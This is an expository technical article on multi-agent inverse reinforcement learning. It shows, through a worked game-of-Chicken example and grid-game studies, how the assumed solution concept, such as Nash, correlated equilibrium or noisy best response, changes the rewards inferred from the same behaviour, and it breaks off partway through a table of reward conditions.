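# How the assumed solution concept changes the rewards inferred from multi-agent behavior

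## Background: inferring rewards when several agents interact

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out what an agent wants from what it does. The researcher looks for a reward function that would explain the agent's demonstrations, which are either a record of its behavior or an estimate of its policy (the rule by which it picks an action in each situation). Biologists have used the technique to study animals, and engineers use it for tasks whose goals are hard to write down as a formula. When several agents share an environment and react to one another, a method for inferring rewards, here called an inferrer, also needs an assumption about how the agents arrived at their joint behavior. Different assumptions can yield different rewards from the same demonstrations.

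### One agent, many rewards

The single-agent problem is modeled as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent observes a state s, takes an action a, collects a reward R(s, a) and moves to a new state s′ with a probability that depends on s and a. It aims to maximize the expected sum of rewards, where a reward t steps ahead is weighted by γᵗ, with a discount factor γ below 1. Inferring the reward means working backwards from the policy, and even perfect knowledge of the policy does not determine the reward. If the reward is zero everywhere, every policy is optimal, so the zero reward explains any behavior. Reward shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for any function Φ of the state, also leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Over a whole run the additions cancel, except for a term that depends only on the starting state.

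An inferrer therefore needs a tie-breaking rule (a prior, penalty or objective for picking one reward among all that fit) and a behavioral model, which links rewards to policies. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that any such model of human behavior will be wrong to some degree. In a companion paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they found that a very mild error in the model can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. Both results concern a single agent. When there are several agents, the behavioral model must also describe how they interact.

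### Markov games

A Markov game extends the Markov decision process to N agents, who all observe the state and act at the same time. The current state s and the joint action a = (a₁, …, a_N) determine the probability of each next state. Each agent i receives its own reward Rᵢ(s, a), which may depend on everyone's actions. A normal-form game, usually written as a payoff table, is a Markov game with a single step and no state. We write π for the joint policy, and a₋ᵢ and π₋ᵢ for the actions and policies of everyone except agent i. Qᵢ(s, a) is agent i's expected discounted sum of rewards if the agents take joint action a in state s and follow π afterwards.

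Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues (2021) point out in *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that "optimal" has no meaning for one agent alone in such a game. When two drivers meet at a narrow bridge, for example, each driver's best action depends on what the other does. Game theory replaces optimality with a solution concept, a rule that links the rewards of all the agents to their joint behavior. The inferrer has to assume a particular solution concept before it can infer the rewards.

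### The main solution concepts

Under centralized control, one decision-maker picks all the actions so as to maximize the sum of the agents' rewards. For every state s and every joint action a,

Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, π(s)) ≥ Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, a),

where Qᵢ(s, π(s)) is the average of Qᵢ over the joint actions that π picks in s. In plain words, nothing the group could do would raise its total, though a single member may well be worse off for it. Freihaut and Ramponi (2024), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace the first multi-agent work on reward inference, by Natarajan and colleagues in 2010, to this assumption. Only the total appears in the inequality. Behavior under centralized control thus carries no information about how the total divides among the agents, and whatever division an inferrer returns comes from its tie-breaking rule.

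A Nash equilibrium has no controller. The agents choose independently, and for every agent i, state s and action aᵢ,

Qᵢ(s, π(s)) ≥ Qᵢ(s, aᵢ, π₋ᵢ(s)).

No agent gains by deviating alone.

A correlated equilibrium drops the independence. Picture a traffic light that recommends "go" to one driver and "stop" to the other: the joint distribution of recommendations is an equilibrium if no driver gains by disobeying the signal. Formally, for every agent i, recommended action aᵢ and alternative a′ᵢ,

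Σ π(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ | s) · [Qᵢ(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − Qᵢ(s, a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over the others' actions a₋ᵢ. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the agents' actions in each state are independent. This has a consequence for inference. If the demonstrations show independent choices, the Nash and the correlated inequalities admit exactly the same rewards, and any gap between a Nash inferrer and a correlated one must come from somewhere else.

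The fourth assumption is noisy best response: each agent picks better actions more often, but not always. The usual version is the logit formula,

πᵢ(aᵢ | s) = exp(λ Q̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ)) / Σ exp(λ Q̄ᵢ(s, a′ᵢ)),

with the sum over all of agent i's actions a′ᵢ. Here Q̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ) is the average of Qᵢ over what the others might do, and λ is the precision. At λ = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as λ grows it approaches a strict best response. When all agents satisfy the formula at once, they are in a quantal response equilibrium, a concept that McKelvey and Palfrey introduced in the 1990s.

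In *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Song and Ermon (2019) proposed a second form, the logistic stochastic best-response equilibrium. It replaces the average Q̄ᵢ with Qᵢ(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ), the value of aᵢ against the actions the others have taken. The agents revise their actions in turn, each responding noisily to the current actions of the rest, and the equilibrium is the long-run distribution of joint actions. Unlike in quantal response, the agents' actions can be correlated.

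With noisy choices, the logit formula replaces the equilibrium inequalities above with equations, in which the log of the ratio between two action probabilities equals λ times the difference in the actions' expected payoffs. The zero reward now fits only an agent that chooses uniformly at random. In a one-shot game, doubling all payoffs and halving λ still leaves the behavior unchanged, so only the product of λ and the payoffs can be recovered. Freihaut and Ramponi also show that the equations determine at most an action's average payoff against the other agent's policy, not the separate entries of the payoff table.

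Some researchers avoid the game altogether through the passive-environment assumption, which treats the other agents as fixed parts of the world. With π₋ᵢ held fixed, agent i faces an ordinary Markov decision process, and single-agent inference looks for a reward Rᵢ(s, aᵢ) under which

Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≥ Vᵢ(π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ)

for every alternative policy π′ᵢ, where Vᵢ is agent i's expected discounted sum of rewards. The agent does as well as it can against opponents who never adapt. For exact equilibria this is the Nash condition again, one agent at a time, and Fu and colleagues proved that the demonstrations do form an (approximate) Nash equilibrium under rewards inferred in this way. What goes missing is the rest of the payoff table, because Rᵢ(s, aᵢ) has no entry for what the others do. Lin, Adams and Beling (2018), in *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Certain General-Sum Stochastic Games*,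 give a useful rule of thumb from finance. A trader among thousands can treat the market as a passive system, since the others' moves largely cancel out; in a market dominated by a few large traders, each has to think about how the others will respond.

### Equilibrium selection and tie-breaking

Two inferrers that assume different solution concepts usually differ in two other ways as well, so a gap between their results may not come from the solution concepts alone.

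The first is equilibrium selection, which determines which equilibrium the agents play when the game has several. An inferrer may assume that agents play the Nash equilibrium with the highest total value. That assumption restricts the rewards further because it compares the observed behavior with equilibria that nobody observed. Selection matters again when the researcher solves the game with the inferred rewards to get a reoptimized policy. Even if the rewards are exactly right, the solver may find a different equilibrium from the one in the demonstrations. Freihaut and Ramponi use noisy best response partly to avoid this problem, since they take the noisy equilibrium to be unique. That holds only when the noise is strong enough. In a coordination game with little noise, the logit equations can have several solutions, one near each pure equilibrium.

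The second is the tie-breaking rule. Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, list the usual remedies for ambiguity: restrict the payoffs to a small family, fix a selection principle such as maximum entropy, or assume bounded rationality. The last is itself a solution concept, so the choices are easy to confuse. Lin and colleagues used a Gaussian prior for centralized control, but for Nash and correlated equilibria they used a linear program that favors large total values and, optionally, rewards with few non-zero entries. They added the preference for large values because the zero reward was the best solution to their first version of the program. They benchmarked against, among others, an older Nash method by Reddy and colleagues, which maximizes the margin between the observed policy and its alternatives. Both Nash methods use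 the same equilibrium inequalities, so when the new one beats the old one, the difference has to come from selection and tie-breaking.

A clean test would change only the inequalities and keep the prior and the selection assumption fixed. Another option is to skip tie-breaking and return every reward that fits, as Barbara and colleagues do for Nash play in two-player payoff tables. This works in theory but is difficult with finite data. An action that an agent never uses only has to be no better than the ones it uses, but an action it uses with any positive probability must be exactly as good as the others it uses. Two policies that no realistic sample could distinguish can therefore have very different sets of fitting rewards. For exact equilibria, Barbara and colleagues prove that no algorithm can learn the set reliably in the worst case unless each action the agents use has some minimum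 probability.

### Measuring the difference between rewards

When the true reward is known, the obvious way to evaluate an inferred reward is to measure its numerical error. Lin and colleagues rescale each inferred reward to run from 0 to 1, then average its absolute difference from the true reward over both agents. Rescaling removes differences in units but not those due to reward shaping, so a reward that induces exactly the right behavior can still have a large error. Lin and colleagues themselves warn that this measure can be misleading.

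Several researchers have built distances between rewards that ignore harmless differences. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed one that does not change when a reward is replaced by an equivalent one with the same optimal policies. Estimates of these distances can be far off. In a simulated robot-arm task in *STARC* (2023), a paper on a related family of distances, the estimate for a shaped reward was about 0.9 when the true distance was 0. These distances are also designed for one agent, and in a game, which differences are harmless depends on the solution concept. For example, adding an amount that depends only on the others' actions to agent i's payoff in a one-shot game leaves agent i's incentives unchanged. Nash, correlated and logit behavior therefore stay the same, but the group's total payoff changes, so a central controller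 might choose differently.

Correlation with the true reward is a looser test. Yu and colleagues report Pearson's coefficient, which measures how close the relationship between the inferred and true values is to a straight line, and Spearman's, which compares only their rankings. Both ignore scale and offset. Correlation can be high across the sampled situations even if the inferred reward is wrong about the one comparison that decides an agent's choice, and it is weak evidence about situations outside the sample.

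Regret looks at behavior instead. It is the most an agent could gain, under the true rewards, by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs:

Regretᵢ(π) = max Vᵢ(π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(π),

with the maximum over agent i's policies π′ᵢ. Some papers take the largest value over the agents; Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning*, add the agents' gains together and call the maximum of that sum exploitability. Regret suits games better than the gap in value between demonstrated and reoptimized policies, because two Nash equilibria of one game can have different values and a gap need not signal a mistake. But zero regret does not mean that the agents play the demonstrated equilibrium, or a good one.

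Regret is also biased toward Nash equilibrium. In a prisoner's dilemma, where each agent gains by defecting although both do better if both cooperate, a central controller would have both cooperate. A method that inferred the rewards perfectly and reproduced that cooperation would still show positive regret. In large games, regret is also hard to measure, because researchers estimate the best deviation by training a policy, and a weak optimizer leads them to underestimate regret. Gleave and colleagues raise the more general problem that any test that relies on a trained policy confounds a bad reward with a failure to optimize it.

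Researchers can also compare two inferred rewards by training an agent on each and having the agents play each other. The result is easy to interpret, and it tests how useful the rewards are for training agents. But a match only ranks the two rewards in one game against one kind of opponent, and agents trained on two useless rewards may draw.

The most demanding test of an inferred reward is to change the game, for example by introducing new partners, different rules, or a different probability of some event. For new partners, Fu and colleagues define a standard that an inferred reward meets if, whatever policies the other agents adopt, the best payoff agent i can reach under the inferred reward is within ε of the best it can reach under the true reward. A reward can pass every test in the original game and still fail in a changed one, because the demonstrations may never have covered the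 relevant entries of the payoff table. Such a failure does not by itself show that the assumed solution concept was wrong, since ordinary ambiguity about the reward can also cause it. A success applies only to the changes the researcher tried.

### Crossed comparisons

A crossed comparison runs every inferrer on demonstrations generated under every solution concept. With four concepts, it has sixteen cells. The inferrer's assumption is right in four of them and wrong in a known way in the other twelve. The worrying cells are those with silent misspecification, where a wrong assumption still fits the demonstrations and the error can't be detected from the fit.

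The full grid is useful because an inferrer with a well-chosen prior might do best on every data set, whatever produced the behavior, and a researcher who tried only one kind of data would wrongly credit its solution concept. Lin and colleagues ran part of such a grid. They tested the inferrer with the matching assumption, a passive-environment inferrer and the older Nash method on each of their grid-game data sets, but they did not test the correlated inferrer, for example, on play under centralized control. Even a full grid isolates the effect of the solution concept only if the true rewards, the prior and the selection assumption are the same in every cell.

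## A worked example: one set of behavior, several inferred payoffs

In the game of Chicken, two drivers approach a crossing, and each can swerve or go straight. If both swerve, each gets 0. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets +1. If both go straight, they crash and each gets c. *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (2026) treats Chicken as the standard example of a correlated equilibrium, with a traffic light as the signal.

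| | Driver 2 swerves | Driver 2 goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Driver 1 swerves | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| Driver 1 goes straight | +1, −1 | c, c |

The payoffs come from the text of Fu and colleagues, who ran their own experiment on the game (their printed table swaps +1 and −1). Suppose a researcher knows every payoff except c, the payoff for a crash, whose true value is −10, and tries to infer it from how the drivers behave. With only one unknown, the effect of each solution concept can be worked out in a few lines of arithmetic.

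Most of those lines use one quantity. If the other driver goes straight with probability p, going straight earns (1 − p) · 1 + p · c on average, and swerving earns (1 − p) · 0 + p · (−1) = −p. The advantage of going straight is therefore

(1 − p + pc) − (−p) = 1 + pc.

### Drivers who take turns

In the first data set, Data A, a signal at the crossing shows "go" to one driver and "swerve" to the other. Each driver gets "go" half the time, and both always obey, so half the records are (straight, swerve) and half are (swerve, straight), with no crashes.

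Under centralized control, only the total payoff matters. The total is 0 if both drivers swerve, 1 − 1 = 0 in each of the recorded outcomes, and 2c in a crash. The recorded outcomes maximize the total as long as 2c ≤ 0, so c can be any number up to 0. If c is between −1 and 0, the game is a prisoner's dilemma rather than Chicken. A driver then loses less by crashing than by yielding, so going straight is better whatever the other driver does. A researcher who chose c = −0.5 and then solved the game for two independent drivers would predict a crash every time.

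Correlated equilibrium requires that neither driver gain by disobeying. A driver who sees "go" knows that the other will swerve, and obeying earns 1 instead of 0, whatever c is. A driver who sees "swerve" knows that the other is coming straight. Obeying earns −1 and disobeying earns c, so c can be at most −1.

A Nash inferrer that looks at each driver's own frequencies sees two people who each go straight half of the time. In a Nash equilibrium, a driver who uses both actions must do equally well with either. Setting the advantage of going straight to zero at p = 1/2 gives

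1 + c/2 = 0, so c = −2.

Roth (2017) does the same kind of calculation in the forward direction, from payoffs to behavior, in the lecture notes *NETS 412*. In his version, a crash gives each driver a payoff of −100 and a driver who stops always gets 0, and he finds that each driver goes with probability 1/101.

Noisy best response gives −2 as well. The logit formula for two actions says that

log(p / (1 − p)) = λ(1 + pc),

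and at p = 1/2 the left side is zero, so c = −2 at any positive precision λ. The precision drops out of the equation, which means these frequencies carry no information about it. A related problem comes up for Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, who study two-player zero-sum games with logit players. They have to rule out uniformly random play before they can recover the payoffs and the precision together.

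An inferrer can also apply Nash to the same records by assuming that the drivers play (straight, swerve) on some days and (swerve, straight) on others, each of which is a Nash equilibrium. The driver who goes straight gets 1 and would get 0 by swerving. The driver who swerves gets −1 and would get c by going straight, so c is at most −1. Correlated equilibrium gives the same bound, because using a signal to pick between two Nash equilibria is itself a correlated equilibrium. So even under Nash, c is exactly −2 if the inferrer treats the records as one mixed equilibrium and at most −1 if the inferrer treats them as two pure ones.

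The true value lies within the inferred range but differs from the exact estimate. Solving the game again shows why. In the symmetric mixed equilibrium, each driver goes straight with probability p = −1/c, independently of the other. This gives the following predictions.

| | Data A | Mixed equilibrium, c = −2 | Mixed equilibrium, c = −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each driver goes straight | 50% | 50% | 10% |
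| Both swerve | 0% | 25% | 81% |
| One straight, one swerves | 100% | 50% | 18% |
| Crash | 0% | 25% | 1% |

With c = −2, the first row matches perfectly and all the others are wrong. If a quarter of encounters ended in a crash, the chance of twenty in a row without one would be about 0.3%. The crash row alone would favor c = −10, which makes twenty crash-free encounters quite likely (82%), but the drivers should then both swerve most of the time, and in Data A they never do. No value of c fixes this, because the mistake is assuming that the drivers choose independently. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) explains, for the traffic light, that a distribution of this kind is not a product of separate choices, so it cannot be a Nash equilibrium of the game.

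An inference method that receives only the two drivers' separate policies can use only the first row, so it can't detect the misspecification. Friedman, Rabanal and colleagues (2021), who study how people play Chicken in the laboratory, first check whether the joint distribution is close to a product of separate distributions, and then ask which equilibrium it resembles. More general tests for a wrong solution concept come later.

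People do behave somewhat like the drivers in Data A. Duffy and Feltovich (2010), in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, had people play Chicken with private recommendations from a third party. Their play differed both from the mixed Nash equilibrium and from play without recommendations. But the subjects typically followed the advice only if it came from a correlated equilibrium that gave higher payoffs than the available Nash equilibria. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, also uses Chicken to show how correlated play can give higher payoffs than Nash play. With c = −10, taking turns gives each driver 0 on average, against −0.1 in the mixed equilibrium. That margin is thin, so real people might not obey the signal in this version of the game.

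### Choosing one value from a range

Most inference methods return a single reward, so they need a tie-breaking rule to pick one value of c from each range above. A rule that picks the largest payoff returns c = 0 under centralized control and c = −1 under correlated equilibrium. A rule that maximizes the summed margin between the recorded actions and their alternatives pushes c as low as the researcher allows. If the researcher has limited payoffs to between −10 and 10, that rule returns −10 under both assumptions. This happens to be the true value, but it comes from the researcher's limit, not the drivers' behavior. The solution concept therefore seems to matter under the first rule but not the second, although the range of c that each concept allows is the same under both rules.

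More data would not help identify c. Taking turns is a correlated equilibrium at every c up to −1 and fits Data A perfectly at each of these values, so an inferrer who looks for the c that makes the observed actions most probable under some correlated equilibrium cannot choose between them.

### A published comparison on correlated Chicken data

Aguirre Salazar, Moatemri and Tatarenko (2026) ran the closest published experiment, in *Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games*. They gave each driver a payoff that is a weighted sum of known features, with true weights of 0.3 and 0.7 for one driver and 0.4 and 0.6 for the other. They computed the maximum-entropy correlated equilibrium (roughly, the most spread-out one), drew 500 to 2,000 joint actions from it, and gave the same samples to three inference methods. Two of the methods assume correlated equilibrium. ICE, an older optimization method, searches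 for payoffs that make the observed frequencies an approximate correlated equilibrium, while CE-ML fits the equilibrium distribution itself by maximum likelihood. The third method, LBR-ML, assumes that both drivers keep revising their actions at the same time, each responding noisily to the other's last action.

They then repeated the comparison in a traffic simulator. The data again came from a correlated equilibrium, but each driver had eight weights. The table gives the average absolute error of the inferred weights.

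| Inferrer | Assumed concept | Chicken, 500 samples | Chicken, 1,000 | Chicken, 2,000 | Traffic, 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | correlated | 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.126 | 0.111 |
| CE-ML | correlated | 0.133 | 0.114 | 0.084 | 0.017 |
| LBR-ML | noisy response | 0.155 | 0.433 | 0.131 | 0.043 |

Guessing 0.5 for every weight, without using the Chicken data, would give an error of 0.15. Only CE-ML does much better than that, and only with the larger samples. In the traffic game, LBR-ML assumes the wrong concept but still has a lower error than ICE, which assumes the right one (0.043 against 0.111), as Aguirre Salazar and colleagues also note. CE-ML's error is 0.017, so it is closer to LBR-ML than to ICE, even though CE-ML and ICE both assume correlated equilibrium. In a third experiment, where a signal guided the simulated drivers, CE-ML predicted 86.4% of decisions correctly and ICE 41.8%.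 Because they share a solution concept, this gap must come from how they estimate the payoffs.

The jump in LBR-ML's error at 1,000 samples coincides with a jump in its fitted precision, from 0.5 to 2 for both drivers. Aguirre Salazar and colleagues attribute the larger error to greater sensitivity to sampling noise when play is less random. It could also come from the usual ambiguity of scale, since a higher precision can offset smaller weights unless something fixes their size. Aguirre Salazar and colleagues report no repeated samples, so it is hard to tell the two explanations apart.

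LBR-ML is also poorly suited to correlated data, because in a two-by-two game its long-run distribution is a product of two separate frequencies, even though its drivers respond to each other. On Data A it gives the same answer as the Nash inferrer, c = −2. A driver goes straight with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−λ)) after the other has swerved, and with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(c + 1))) after the other has gone straight. For a long-run frequency of one half, these two probabilities must add up to 1, which happens only if c + 1 = −1.

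The comparison is incomplete. The paper reports no LBR-ML results for the experiment with the signal, and for simulated drivers without any coordination it reports only LBR-ML, on the grounds that the correlated inferrers no longer fit.

### Independent drivers: why Nash and correlated inference agree

In the second data set, Data B, the drivers have no signal. Each driver goes straight 20% of the time, independently of the other, so both swerve in 64% of encounters, only one goes straight in 32% (16% for each driver), and they crash in 4%.

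This is the case in which Nash and correlated inferrers face the same constraints. To prove it for any game, write the joint distribution as a product, π(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) = πᵢ(aᵢ) · π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ), and put it into the correlated inequality. The factor πᵢ(aᵢ) does not depend on what the others do, so it comes out of the sum:

πᵢ(aᵢ) · [Q̄ᵢ(aᵢ) − Q̄ᵢ(a′ᵢ)] ≥ 0,

where Q̄ᵢ(aᵢ) is again the average payoff of aᵢ against the others' play. If agent i never uses aᵢ, the left side is zero and the inequality holds automatically. If agent i does use it, dividing by πᵢ(aᵢ) leaves Q̄ᵢ(aᵢ) ≥ Q̄ᵢ(a′ᵢ) for every alternative. So every action that the agent uses is a best response, and an agent who mixes only best responses cannot gain by deviating. That is the Nash condition.

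The converse also holds. In a Nash equilibrium, the agent's average payoff is at least as high as the payoff of any single action. This is possible only if every action the agent uses has the maximum payoff, so each is a best response. Multiplying the best-response inequality by πᵢ(aᵢ) gives the correlated inequality. In a Markov game, the same argument applies in each state, because Qᵢ depends only on the rewards and the joint policy, and both inferrers use the same joint policy.

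In Data B, a driver who went straight had a 20% chance of crashing, and a driver who swerved would have had the same chance by going straight. The signal in Data A had separated these two cases. Without it, the correlated inequality for "straight" requires 1 + 0.2c ≥ 0, and the one for "swerve" requires 1 + 0.2c ≤ 0, so c must be −5. The Nash condition gives the same value.

The proof applies to true probabilities, and the drivers' choices are rarely exactly independent in raw counts. If 100 encounters include 64 double swerves, 16 cases of each driver going straight alone, and 4 crashes, both inferrers return exactly −5. With one more crash and one fewer double swerve, the correlated inequalities require both c ≥ −4.2 and c ≤ −4.9, so no value fits. With one fewer crash and one more double swerve, they allow any value from −6.3 to −5.1. A Nash inferrer that uses only each driver's own frequency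 would return −4.8 with the extra crash and −5.3 with one fewer. A researcher who ran both inferrers on real records could easily mistake this sampling error for an effect of the solution concept.

### Independent drivers: control and noise

Centralized control does worse on Data B. The average total is 0.04 · 2c = 0.08c. For the behavior to be optimal, this average must be at least 0, the total when both swerve, so c ≥ 0. It must also be at least 2c, the total when they crash, so c ≤ 0. Therefore c = 0, which makes the total zero in every outcome, and Data B fits only because any behavior would.

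Adding noise to the controller changes the inferred c, but the controller assumption still doesn't fit the observed behavior. A controller who picks joint actions by the logit formula at precision 1 would need c of about −1.04 to produce 4% crashes. But the three crash-free outcomes have the same total payoff, so such a controller would choose each of them 32% of the time, while they actually occur 64%, 16% and 16% of the time.

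Noisy best response by each driver fits much better. At p = 0.2 the odds of going straight are 1 to 4, so the logit formula becomes

−ln 4 = λ(1 + 0.2c), which gives c = −5 − (5 ln 4)/λ.

The inferred c is −11.9 at precision 1 and −8.5 at precision 2. At precision ln 4, about 1.39, it is −10, the true value, because Data B describes drivers with c = −10 who choose with that much noise. As the precision λ grows, the inferred c approaches the Nash answer of −5. This agrees with McKelvey and Palfrey's proof in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (1995) that logit equilibria approach Nash equilibria as the errors vanish.

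The crash payoffs inferred under noise are all below −5 because noise pulls choices toward 50–50. Drivers who go straight only 20% of the time despite the noise must prefer swerving, which requires a crash to be worse than −5. Nash inference treats the 20% as a deliberate balance, with equal expected payoffs for going straight and swerving. If the drivers had gone straight more than half of the time, allowing for noise would have raised the inferred crash payoff above the Nash value.

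Crash payoffs of −5, −8.5, −10 and −11.9 all reproduce Data B exactly, each under its own solution concept and precision, and so does every other value below −5 at some precision. More encounters of the same kind would not narrow them down. In the games of Virk and colleagues, where all the payoffs are unknown, a wrong precision mainly changes the overall scale of the payoffs and leaves their relative sizes intact. In Chicken, the researcher already knows the +1 and −1 payoffs, which fix the scale, so the whole error goes into the inferred crash payoff.

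The logit formula already restricts the noise fairly strictly. *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) showed that without further assumptions about the errors, quantal response equilibrium can rationalize any distribution of behavior in any normal-form game. A good fit to each player's own frequencies is therefore almost no evidence for it. It still could not produce the turn-taking in Data A, because its players choose independently.

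The noisy simultaneous revisions assumed by Aguirre Salazar and colleagues cannot produce Data B at any precision. After the other driver has swerved, going straight is worth 1 more than swerving, so a driver goes straight at least half the time. Even if drivers never went straight after the other had done so, they would still go straight at least one third of the time in the long run. Two inferrers that both assume "noisy best response" can therefore reach different conclusions about whether the same data are possible.

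The exact fits also depend on equilibrium selection. With c = −5, Chicken has two pure Nash equilibria besides the mixed one, and if the solver finds either of them, one driver always goes straight and the other always swerves. At c = −10 and precision ln 4, the noisy model also has two solutions besides the symmetric one, in which one driver goes straight about 80% of the time and the other almost never does. The reoptimized policy matches Data B only if the solver finds the symmetric solution.

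### When the payoff for going straight doubles

The inferred values come apart once the game changes. Suppose the gain from going straight while the other swerves rises from 1 to 2, and everything else stays the same. The advantage of going straight becomes

2(1 − p) + pc − (−p) = 2 + p(c − 1).

In the symmetric Nash equilibrium, 2 + p(c − 1) = 0, so p = 2/(1 − c), and c = −5 gives p = 2/6, or 33%. For the noisy model, log(p / (1 − p)) = λ(2 + p(c − 1)) must be solved numerically. With the true c and the true precision, the drivers go straight about 25% of the time.

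| Assumption | Inferred c | Straight, gain of 1 | Straight, gain of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash, or correlated with independent play | −5 | 20% | 33.3% |
| Noisy best response, precision 1 | −11.9 | 20% | 24.3% |
| Noisy best response, precision ln 4 (true) | −10 | 20% | 25.3% |
| Noisy best response, precision 2 | −8.5 | 20% | 26.5% |

Assuming the wrong precision adds little error to the prediction here, even though it moves c by 1.9 in one case and 1.5 in the other, because the wrong precision largely compensates for the wrong c. Assuming exact equilibrium produces a much larger error of 8 percentage points, which is worse than the error from assuming that the drivers would stay at 20%.

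The consequences are larger for someone who trains an agent on the inferred payoff. Suppose an engineer builds a car that maximizes its expected payoff against these drivers, who now go straight 25.3% of the time. With c = −5, the value that explained the old behavior perfectly, going straight beats swerving by 2 − 6 · 0.253 = 0.48, so the car always goes straight and crashes in about a quarter of its encounters. With the true c, going straight is worse by 0.78, so the car should always swerve.

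Observing the drivers in the changed game would also expose the mistake. If they went straight 25.3% of the time, the Nash condition would give c = −6.9, which contradicts the −5 from Data B. Solving the two logit equations, one for each version of the game, would give both c = −10 and the precision. *Efficiently characterizing games consistent with perturbed equilibrium observations* (2016) develops this idea for correlated equilibrium, using play from several versions of a game with altered payoffs and making no assumption about which equilibrium the players select.

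## Two grid games and inferrers with different equilibrium assumptions

In the Chicken example, only one payoff was unknown. In *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for General-sum Stochastic Games* (2018; journal version 2019), Lin, Adams and Beling tried to recover the complete reward functions of two agents who move around a small board. They built a separate inferrer for each of several solution concepts, and each one beat two older methods by a wide margin. But the new inferrers also differ from the older methods in other ways, and the older methods' errors suggest that those differences matter more than the solution concept.

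### The boards and the rules

Two agents, A and B, each try to reach a home cell. They move at the same time, one step up, down, left or right, and an agent that walks into a wall stays where it is. If both try to enter the same cell, they collide and return to their previous cells, except in the bottom row. In the first game, the agents have separate homes. In the second, they share one home cell, and there are two barriers. An agent that tries to move down through a barrier succeeds half the time.

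An agent that gets home receives 1, discounted by the time it took, and the game ends at once. The slower agent gets nothing.

Lin and colleagues used four solution concepts on these boards. One is centralized control, which they call a cooperative strategy. Two others are the correlated equilibrium and the Nash equilibrium with the highest total value. The fourth, the coordination equilibrium, is a Nash equilibrium in which each agent gets the most that any joint action could give it. In their example, the Stag Hunt, two hunters get 2 each if they hunt a stag together, while a hunter who goes after a hare gets 1 whatever the other does. Hunting the stag together is the coordination equilibrium. For the coordination equilibrium, they also changed the grid games' reward rule so that neither agent receives anything unless both get home at the same moment.

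On the first board, the solution concept can determine whether A goes home or waits. Suppose A is one step from home and B is two steps from its own. If A goes home now, A gets 1 and B gets 0. If A waits a turn, say by walking into a wall, both arrive together and each gets γ, the discount factor. A central controller compares totals and makes A wait whenever 2γ is greater than 1. A self-interested A goes home, because 1 is greater than γ. Under the coordination rule, even a self-interested A waits, because going home alone earns nothing.

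A researcher who sees A wait can therefore explain it with two different reward functions. Under centralized control, A and B may each want only to be home. Under Nash or coordination equilibrium, A must gain something from B's arrival or lose something by arriving alone.

### Demonstrations from Q-learning

To produce the demonstrations, Lin and colleagues trained the agents with a multi-agent form of Q-learning, a standard method that improves estimates of Qᵢ(s, a) by trial and error. In state s the agents take a joint action a, observe their rewards and land in state s′. The algorithm then updates each agent's estimate:

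Qᵢ(s, a) ← (1 − α) Qᵢ(s, a) + α [(1 − γ) rᵢ(s, a) + γ Vᵢ(s′)],

where the learning rate α shrinks over time. The solution concept enters through Vᵢ(s′). The algorithm treats the current Q-values in s′ as a payoff table, solves that one-step game under the chosen concept, and uses agent i's payoff in the solution. Under centralized control it picks the joint action with the highest total, while under Nash it picks the Nash equilibrium with the highest total. Lin and colleagues took the correlated and coordination versions from earlier work and wrote similar algorithms for the other two.

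They justify the method by saying that each of these solutions is unique, but the highest-total equilibrium is not always unique. In the Chicken game of the previous section, (straight, swerve) and (swerve, straight) are both Nash equilibria with a total of 0, and no equilibrium has a higher total. In any symmetric game, swapping the players' strategies in an asymmetric equilibrium gives another equilibrium with the same total. When equilibria tie, the way the solver breaks the tie determines which behavior goes into the demonstrations.

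Each inferrer then received the finished policy for every state, the movement rules and the name of the solution concept. These inputs contained no sampling error or noise. Lin and colleagues assume that the researcher either knows the policies and the concept or can estimate them accurately.

### What each inferrer requires of the rewards

All the inferrers rely on the fact that, once the policy is known, Q-values are linear in the rewards. Write rᵢ for the list of agent i's rewards, with one entry for every state and joint action. Let B be the matrix that averages such a list over the joint actions the policy picks in each state. G holds the probabilities of moving between states under the policy, and P holds the probabilities of moving to each state after each joint action. Then

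Vᵢ = B rᵢ + γ G Vᵢ, so Vᵢ = (I − γG)⁻¹ B rᵢ,

and

Qᵢ = rᵢ + γ P Vᵢ = D rᵢ, with D = I + γ P (I − γG)⁻¹ B.

The demonstrations and the rules of movement completely determine D, so every equilibrium inequality on Q-values becomes a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. In the table, Bₐ replaces the policy with the joint action a in every state, and B with subscript a₁ replaces only agent 1's part of the policy.

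| Assumed concept | Condition on the rewards |
|---|---|
| Centralized control | (B − Bₐ) D (r₁ + r₂) ≥ 0 for every joint action a |
| Nash equilibrium | (B − B_a₁) D r₁ ≥ 0 for every a₁, and likewise for agent 2 |
| Coordination equilibrium | the Nash conditions, and (B − Bₐ) D rᵢ ≥ 0 for both agents and every a |
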